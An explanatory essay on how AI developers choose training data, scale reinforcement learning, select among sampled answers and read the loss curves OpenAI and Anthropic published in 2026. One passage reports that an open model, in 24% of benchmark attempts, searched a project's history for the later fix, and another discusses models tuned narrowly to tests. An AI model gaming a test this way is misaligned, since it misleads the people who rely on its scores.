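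Such small models predict surprisingly well how data mixtures will rank at larger scale. In *Olmix*, the study behind the method, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. The rankings had a correlation above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million, a size recommended as part of an earlier method.

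The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software development than the web does. Ai2 tested it by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Bits per byte were 0.056 lower on average than with the natural proportions, and 0.209 lower on the most improved task. Results were worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, by at most 0.035.

Ai2 repeated the procedure for programming languages and for academic documents, keeping the earlier proportions fixed each time. Within each web topic, it discarded the 40% of pages that a classifier rated lowest and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In the final 5.9 trillion tokens, web pages made up 76%, academic documents 14% and code 7%. Code was only 1.5% of the available text, so the models were trained on it about three times.

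The first round used another group's web collection because Ai2's own was not ready, and the team assumed that the same proportions would suit both. The team also did not train a second 32-billion-parameter model on the natural proportions, so nobody knows how much the mixture helped at full size.

To check that the method responds to the goal it is given, the team optimised separate data mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code. The table shows bits per byte for billion-parameter models, where lower is better.

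| Mixture | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture did best on its own subject. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mixture's slightly worse results to trade-offs between goals, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixture optimised for mathematics beat the final one on question answering and mathematics and was only 0.008 worse on code. Fixing proportions in stages may also have made the final mixture worse.

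The average that Ai2 minimised also reflects a decision about what the model is for. Chen and colleagues counted each programming language as a separate task in their experiments. Under that rule, a benchmark in the Easy suite that was translated into 17 programming languages would count 17 times, while a medical exam would count once.

Ai2 faced the same decision more openly in *midtraining*, a shorter stage in which it trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of more specialised text. It tried one mixture without mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and another without question-answering and instruction data. The model trained on the second mixture scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on non-scientific multiple-choice questions, compared with 57.3 and 77.4 for the final mixture. Ettinger and colleagues preferred the final mixture as a "healthy balance", but a company building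 a tool for engineers could reasonably have preferred the second.

The 32-billion-parameter model beat its Olmo 2 predecessor on all four held-back benchmarks, including programming (21.8 to 8.2) and mathematics (29.6 to 22.0). This suggests that the team had not merely fitted its choices to the development tests. But the score on MedQA, a medical exam in the development set, fell from 62.2 to 53.8, even though medicine was one of the priorities. The average for scientific multiple-choice questions fell by less than a point, so a developer watching only the averages could have missed the drop.

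### The argument that allocation crowds out evaluation

Ai2 may be unusual in designing benchmarks to choose its training data. Critics of scaling can argue that developers who treat development as efficient allocation tend to neglect such work, starting with their budgets. A company that can forecast the loss of a larger run can tell investors roughly what another billion dollars of compute will buy. Nobody can make a similar forecast of how useful a model will be to a nurse, so a team that wants to find out has a weaker case for funding. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe the underlying difference in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They argue that researchers can test the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, because it is precise, but not the claim that new abilities will appear, partly because good measures of those abilities in realistic settings are lacking.

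The allocation formula has no term for what the text is about. The quality of the text affects only the fitted constants, which stay fixed while the developer solves for N and D, so a developer who works only from the solution will never learn that different text would have been a better use of the money. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, points out that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed distribution of text, though people apply the idea much more widely. It warns that "the model learns the dataset not necessarily what you want". It argues that better prediction of web pages improves a weak model at almost everything but adds very little to a strong model's ability to solve new mathematical problems, which are rare on the web.

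The choice of training text can greatly affect how much compute a model needs. In a test with 64 kinds of text, a billion-parameter model trained on Chen and colleagues' best mixture reached a given level of task performance in about a third of the training steps required with the natural proportions. Czech and colleagues estimated that Meta's imperfect split between parameters and tokens wasted 6.5% of Llama 3's compute. Few serious developers would use the natural proportions, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but choosing the right text still looks more valuable than choosing the right split.

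If developers test a model only after the large training run, they get the results too late to change its size or pretraining text. They can still use the results to guide post-training or decide whether to delay the release.

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research lab Cohere Labs, disputes that more compute reliably improves performance. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while companies that run large data centres are committing another $500 billion to chips and related infrastructure. Hooker's earlier *On the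 Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) also questions whether bigger is always better, in the context of rules that single out models by their training compute. If regulators also rely on compute, people have another reason to focus on what is easy to count.

Hooker's examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence against scaling with compute, because the small Llama 3 model was heavily overtrained and took more compute to train than Chinchilla. Its success supports the view that the choice and amount of training text deserve as much attention as model size.

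Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether further gains from scaling are worth their cost for most uses, and suspects that good-enough models are much smaller than the largest current ones. Answering that question would require testing models on those uses, because a loss curve does not show how good a model needs to be for them.

### The argument that allocation pays for evaluation

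The argument against crowding-out is that developers can afford to evaluate during development only because small experiments predict large ones. By the 6ND estimate, the 120 models in Ai2's swarm for web topics took about 6.5 × 10^19 operations, or 0.006% of the pretraining compute of the 32-billion-parameter model. The check with a billion-parameter model took another 0.06%. Comparing two mixtures at full size would have required a second full run. Ai2 puts the cost of developing its largest reasoning model, mostly pretraining, at 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million.

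Ai2 also used methods from scaling research. It trained its small models on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and it limited repetition partly because of Muennighoff and colleagues' findings. Finding the best mixture was also an allocation problem, since the team divided a fixed number of tokens among topics to minimise a predicted loss. That loss was calculated on answers to chosen tasks, so Ai2 was applying the same mathematics to a choice based on evaluation.

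Other developers also choose data by task results. Meta used benchmarks to select Llama 3's training mixture. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes the main work on data today as matching the text to the desired abilities. According to the essay, as those abilities become rarer in ordinary text, laboratories pay people to demonstrate them or use other models to generate examples.

Ai2's records show that it rejected plausible ideas because of test results. For midtraining, the team considered 25 sources of mathematical text, ran 80 short experiments on them and kept five. It dropped four of five subsets of a synthetic collection because they did worse than natural text. It also abandoned its optimised topic proportions for that stage after they brought no improvement.

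In Ai2's case, the claim that allocation displaces evaluation looks wrong. But predictable tasks may still get too much weight, since a test like CruxEval can lose influence because it is noisy. Ai2 partly compensated by measuring loss on real conversations between users and chatbots, excluding tokens that mostly reflect chat style. This covered a wider range of subjects, but it still measures how well a model predicts text.

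### Records that could settle the question

To find out which account fits the industry, researchers would need to know how developers made particular decisions. A useful record would list the options the developers compared, the measure they used, the date of each result and who made the final choice. It would also list the tests they rejected and why.

The most informative cases are those where predicted loss and task results disagreed. If developers regularly relied on the loss even when they had the resources to compare task results, that would support the crowding-out argument. So would stagnant spending on new tests while training budgets grew, or development sets that narrowed towards tasks with smooth curves. Frequent decisions to accept a higher loss for better task scores would support the other side.

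As a modest first step, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the previous generation, asks developers to state which tasks they monitored during development and which they held back. Ai2 notes that a test it never looked at may have guided the development of a competitor's model, which would make comparing the two models on that test unfair.

Companies that keep their models closed may publish much less, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Ai2 publishes detailed records because openness is part of its purpose, so its practices may not be a reliable guide to how commercial laboratories work.

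## Reinforcement learning: spending compute against a task score

Ai2 used task scores to choose the text for Olmo 3, but pretraining still minimised the loss on that text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL therefore uses compute to raise a task score directly. The developer has to choose the tasks and the grader before the run starts, and that choice determines what the compute improves.

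In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an RL counterpart to the pretraining scaling law. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one chip). They note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from its o1 reasoning model to o3.

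### How a graded answer changes the model

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Training compared each reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions were right, the average was −0.5, so a right solution was 1.5 above the average and a wrong one was 0.5 below it. Training made the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

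If all 16 solutions get the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. With independent attempts, this happens about 85% of the time on a problem that the model solves either 1% or 99% of the time, and almost never on one that it solves half the time. A developer who picks problems that are too easy or too hard therefore spends compute on solutions the model can't learn from. Khatri and colleagues left groups with identical rewards out of the calculation, and permanently removed a problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts.

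The grader also limits which tasks developers can choose. Software can check a formula or run tests on a program, but it cannot reliably judge whether a letter to a patient is clear and kind. For tasks like that, developers need human graders or a model that imitates human judgements, and RL can exploit that model's mistakes.

### A curve with a ceiling

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

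R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and C_mid together describe efficiency.

The choice with the higher ceiling may not be the more efficient one. The table uses the published constants for two runs, one limited to about 14,000 tokens per solution and the other to about 32,000, and assumes that both started from a pass rate of 30%.

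| GPU-hours | Shorter solutions (ceiling 61.0%) | Longer solutions (ceiling 64.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared raw scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the shorter limit and end up with the lower ceiling. Larger batches of problems also slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

When the researchers changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, two changes raised the ceiling considerably. The first, calculating the model's final layer more precisely, took it from 52% to 61%. The model generated solutions on different chips from the ones used to train it, and small rounding differences between them had been distorting the updates. The second was a new formula for weighting each token's update. Changes to how the recipe averaged updates or rescaled rewards mainly affected efficiency.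 The larger Llama 4 Scout, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, also had a higher ceiling, at 71%, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

These labels depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had about the same ceiling, within a 2-percentage-point margin of error. Within ScaleRL, even the precision fix hardly mattered for the smaller model, though it still helped Scout. A developer therefore cannot assume that a change that raised one recipe's ceiling will raise another's.

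### Forecasting the second half of a run

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores closely followed the extended curve.

This was a much easier forecast than those for GPT-4 or Llama 3. It covered the rest of a single run, so the developer had to use half the compute budget before making it. By the published constants, the model had also already made 93% of its possible gain at the halfway point, and it had made 98% by the end. The second half could have added only about 3 percentage points even if the model had started from a score of zero. The forecast for Scout was somewhat harder, since it used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 45,000.

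The result is better evidence for the shape of the curve. A power law fitted to the first half of the largest run gave a ceiling of 100% when the first 1,500 GPU-hours were left out, and 74% when the first 5,000 were. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases, and the actual scores levelled off near 65%. To choose between recipes, the researchers fitted curves to scores up to 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores at 16,000, which halves the compute for each comparison.

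The choice of score matters in other kinds of RL too. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward did not improve smoothly with compute, but an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The Elo rating also allowed forecasts across a gap in compute of up to a hundredfold.

### How far the gains transferred

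Khatri and colleagues measured all these pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. They also tested the models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tested a model trained on both mathematics and code on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. AIME scores rose with compute, and the runs that did better on the held-out problems generally did better on outside benchmarks, but the researchers did not fit a forecast for those benchmarks. In runs with small batches, outside scores stalled early while the held-out pass rate kept rising, so a developer who watched only the fitted curve would have missed the stall.

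In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks less similar to their training tasks. They trained two models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task. The accuracy of forecasts from early training also varied with the mixture of problems and the subject tested. These results show that a higher score on the training subject does not reliably predict scores on other subjects. They provide little evidence about transfer after long training, because the runs lasted only 200 steps, compared with 7,400 for the largest ScaleRL run.

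### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The ScaleRL curve applies to one pretrained model, so it does not show whether spending the same compute on pretraining would have improved the results more. Testing that with large language models would take many expensive runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, then applied RL to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

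Pretraining loss predicted the puzzle score well at any given amount of RL compute. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed number of points to a model's score, and that number was larger for models pretrained on more games. As the total compute budget grew, RL's share of the best runs for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, the model was too weak for RL to achieve much, so compute was better spent on pretraining. Further pretraining added less as the budget grew, and RL became the better use.

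Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it. In both experiments the pretraining text was closely related to the tasks, which probably helps explain why loss worked so well. They did not estimate ceilings, because the S-shaped curve gives a reliable estimate only once a run's score has leveled off.

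The best split also depends on how many attempts the finished system will make. In the chess experiments, RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, it did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and extra pretraining often raised that chance more. Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised single-attempt success but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, though that share sometimes rose. On a set of programming contest problems, the share moved in opposite directions for two Qwen3 models, one trained on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and code. On a planning task where the original Qwen3 rarely succeeded, RL on mathematics raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

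One explanation is that RL makes a model favour some ways of solving a problem over others. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may still have been capable of those approaches, since 16 attempts would easily miss a rare one.

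### Many attempts, one answer

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model by using more compute at run time. The model can reason for longer, or make several attempts and let a *selector* choose one. Emadi reviewed studies of this and other uses of compute, and found three recurring ways in which their measurements differ from what a developer needs to know. Some studies count a success before the system has chosen an answer, some give the system information it won't have in use, and some leave out costs.

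Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8^10, or 10.7%, so the chance that at least one is right, known as *coverage*, is 89.3%. But the user sees only the answer the selector picks. If it picks a correct answer 65% of the time when one is available, the user gets a correct answer 0.893 × 0.65 = 58% of the time.

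Emadi compares this with a better selector under the same budget of 12 units. Each attempt uses 1 unit, and selection adds 0.1 or 0.8 units per attempt, depending on the selector. All the figures are invented.

| | Cheap selector | Better selector |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 6 |
| Total cost | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Coverage | 89% | 74% |
| Picks a correct answer when there is one | 65% | 95% |
| User gets a correct answer | 58% | 70% |

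A developer who maximised coverage would choose the worse system. No number of attempts would get the low-compute selector to 70%, because full coverage would give only 65%.

The 89% also assumes that attempts at the same question are independent. If a model scores 20% on a test because it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each question still solve only 20% of the test. On real tests, the share solved falls somewhere between 20% and 89%.

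A common selection rule is to return the most frequent answer. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), more attempts make a correct answer more likely to appear but no easier to select, because the difficulty lies in recognising it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With 100 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but it is the most frequent answer less than 10% of the time, so a single attempt, with its 20% chance, would do better.

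Selection works well when the system has a good way to check answers. In the programming experiments of *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), 457 sets of attempts contained a correct program, and selection using each problem's public examples returned a correct one in 453 of them. In the mathematics experiments, another model judged the answers. For one of the models tested, a set of attempts contained a correct answer more often than a direct answer was correct, but the answers chosen by the judge were no more accurate than direct answers.

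Extra attempts can do harm even when the checker is fairly accurate. In another of Emadi's examples, the system stops at the first answer that its checker accepts, and gives no answer if the checker rejects them all. The model is again right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Going from one permitted attempt to ten raises the chance of a correct answer from 18% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong one from 4% to 17%. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, each extra attempt does more harm than good on average, even if compute is free. A benchmark that gives zero points both for wrong answers and for no answer would show only the increase in correct answers.

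Emadi discusses a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues that matched the method to each question's difficulty. It reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems as a standard method with as little as a quarter of the run-time compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. The main comparison estimated difficulty from the answer key, which a deployed system would not have, and a second version used a trained checker instead. Both versions drew 2,048 answers per question to make the estimate. The largest search in the experiments used 256 answers, so for a question asked once, estimating difficulty would take eight times as many answers as that search. The study also did not itemise the compute for training the checkers.

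There might still be a saving after these costs if a developer found a cheap way to estimate difficulty and spread the cost of training over many users. Emadi suggests working out how large the omitted costs would have to be to reverse the ranking. If system A appears to cost $10,000 less than system B at the same quality, A remains cheaper unless its omitted costs exceed B's by more than $10,000.

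### When tests shape the model

People who worry that allocation crowds out evaluation can find support in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever called scaling up pretraining "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that adds compute and data knows it will get some improvement, whereas researchers looking for a new idea may find nothing.

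But Sutskever also described the opposite problem, in which evaluation has too much influence. Models do very well on difficult tests and then fail in basic ways. For example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first. Sutskever suggested that RL may make models too narrowly focused, or that companies, wanting good scores at release, may take inspiration from the tests when they design RL *environments*, the tasks and graders that a model trains on. Patel replied that the real reward hackers were the human researchers who focus too much on the tests. Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

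Sutskever presented this as a possibility and gave no data, but other accounts make it plausible. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that laboratories prioritise about 50 tests. They tune their models to improve on these and publish some of the results. Outsiders can't tell which public benchmarks a company tuned for and which it held back. Training and evaluation also increasingly share environment code. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Which environments to build, and how many, is now a substantial spending decision.

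Sutskever contrasted this with pretraining, where developers used all the data they could get and did not have to think hard about what to include. That overstates the difference, since Meta and Ai2 both used benchmarks to choose pretraining text. RL differs in that developers can take the idea for training tasks from a test, then use the same test as evidence that training worked.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Lambert describes another weakness. In 24% of its attempts, an open model searched a project's history for the later change that fixed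 the bug.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. That score reflects a real gain in ability, but the test can no longer help a developer choose between two strong models. The problems with SWE-bench Verified are more serious, because they make it unclear what a high score means.

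### Better tests as the remedy

Shunyu Yao, an AI researcher, argues in the 2025 essay *The Second Half* that evaluation is becoming more important than training. Yao thinks pretraining, scale and reasoning now form a recipe that works on many tasks, so a specialised method might improve a score by 5% while the next general model improves it by 30%. Writing a harder exam does not help for long, because the same recipe soon solves it. Yet AI has beaten most people at exams without changing the economy much, which Yao calls the utility problem.

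Yao answers by questioning how tests work. In most benchmarks, a model works alone on a task until it finishes, but a customer-service agent has to deal with the customer throughout. Most benchmarks also treat tasks as independent, although a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as it becomes familiar. A benchmark that scores 500 separate repairs doesn't measure that kind of learning, so developers who rely on it have little reason to work on memory.

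This is a good reply to the claim that tests have too much influence, because a developer who stopped testing would still have to choose RL tasks and would know less about the results. But a new benchmark can become a training target as soon as it is public. Patel raised two possible responses to Sutskever's puzzle. Developers could widen the set of environments, so that a programming model trains on building good applications as well as winning competitions, or they could find a training method that lets a model apply what it learns in one environment to others. Cheng and colleagues' results give some support to the first response, since adding programming problems improved programming. But they also show that developers would have to keep adding subjects for as long as the gains remain narrow.

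Developers need to hold back whole kinds of task to find out whether gains are narrow. Problems held out from the training collection, like those behind the ScaleRL curve, only test whether the model can solve more problems of the same kind. If a model was trained on mathematics and programming competitions, developers could also test it on long repairs to unfamiliar software, without using the results to adjust the training. Such tests are expensive, and Lambert reports that a thorough run of a modern set of tests for agents can cost more than $100,000. They also need secure graders. For the repairs, developers would have to remove the project's later history and check the result in a separate environment that the model cannot reach.

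## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Outsiders had long known how the largest commercial models scored on benchmarks, but not how well they predicted text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling study.

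Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each laboratory could set "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Laboratories would then use loss to help decide whether to train a stronger model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published its curve to explain how it divides a training budget.

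### Thirteen models on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, which it had also used for its GPT-4 forecast. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of Kaplan's reply, gives more precise figures for the later models. The last column of the table, one divided by the perplexity, is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

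| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The change in loss looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

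Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compressing text and predicting it are equivalent, because a program can store a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂(p) bits. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5's predictions and about 137 with GPT-6.2 Astra's. To save that space, GPT-6.2 Astra has to use regularities in the code that GPT-3.5 missed.

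机器之心 also lists Pachocki's practical reasons for basing limits on loss. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks do. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which matters if that stage is itself risky. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

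Developers can also forecast loss from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could often tell before a large run whether the model would cross a limit.

Developers who set a limit on loss could not tell what a model would be able to do beyond it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the proposal, includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit. Somebody who knew in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 would have had no basis for expecting new mathematics at that value rather than at 0.85 or 0.65. Developers would therefore have to set limits by testing the models they have and guessing how much margin to leave.

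### Why the fall sped up in 2026

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not compute, so it shows a trend rather than a scaling law. Compute budgets grow over time while text, architectures and training methods improve, and any of these changes could produce the same fall in loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

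OpenAI has not published the constants of its fitted curve, so even how much more compute would produce the same drop in loss is unclear. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76, and the reducible part is proportional to 1/C^0.1, where C is compute. If the irreducible loss on this code were 0.50, the reducible part would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.26, which takes about 74 times the compute. If the irreducible loss were 0.20, the same drop in total loss would take about 9 times the compute.

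Two days after OpenAI published the trend, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models, leaving out the internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers only about nine months. According to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

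gw objects that METR should have started with a more ordinary explanation for the sevenfold acceleration than a large speedup in research itself, perhaps from AI doing more of it. OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and used computing capacity it already had, loss would drop steeply for a while without any change in the underlying pace of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation must be more convincing to be accepted.

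The published numbers fit this account fairly well. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The average fall was 0.041 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better by this measure. If this account is right, extending the 2026 slope into 2027 means extrapolating from a recovery. But there could have been a real acceleration as well, because AI may have helped to solve the pretraining problems.

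The dates also add uncertainty. METR plotted each model by its release date, which can come months after pretraining ends, and several products may share a pretrained model. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, 0.904, so o1 probably added a later point to the chart without a new pretraining run, which makes the earlier line look flatter. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know when each pretraining run finished, how much compute it used and which products were built on it.

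### Tokenizers, a small test set and more code in training

Critics also asked whether the way loss was measured could explain the shape of the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would be 0.859 per old token, and the chart would leave out most of its improvement over GPT-4. Correcting for that would make the earlier decline steeper and could reduce METR's ratio from seven to around four. It would not remove the 2026 drop unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in a way that lowered the loss.

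OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average loss over 100,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of about 0.006. Tokens in the same program are far from independent, so the real error could be several times larger, although using the same set for every model cancels some of it. This error is too small to explain a drop of 0.14, but it makes a difference of 0.002, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, uninformative.

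The philosopher Toby Ord said the graph's shape might be an artefact, and also pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code. Roberts and colleagues varied the training text of small models and found that adding code lowers the loss on a codebase faster than the loss on other text. The acceleration could therefore partly reflect a change in what OpenAI trains on.

Other models provide some evidence on this point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculated losses for the base models of 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. He used only text written after the models' training data ended and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the choice of collection hardly affected the main result. Ivanov concludes that the use of code probably doesn't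 matter much. This supports using code as a general yardstick, but it can't rule out that OpenAI's own mixture changed at the start of 2026. Publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose would answer the question.

### Anthropic's curve

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan also published scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table lists some of the values that 机器之心 reports.

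| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
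| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

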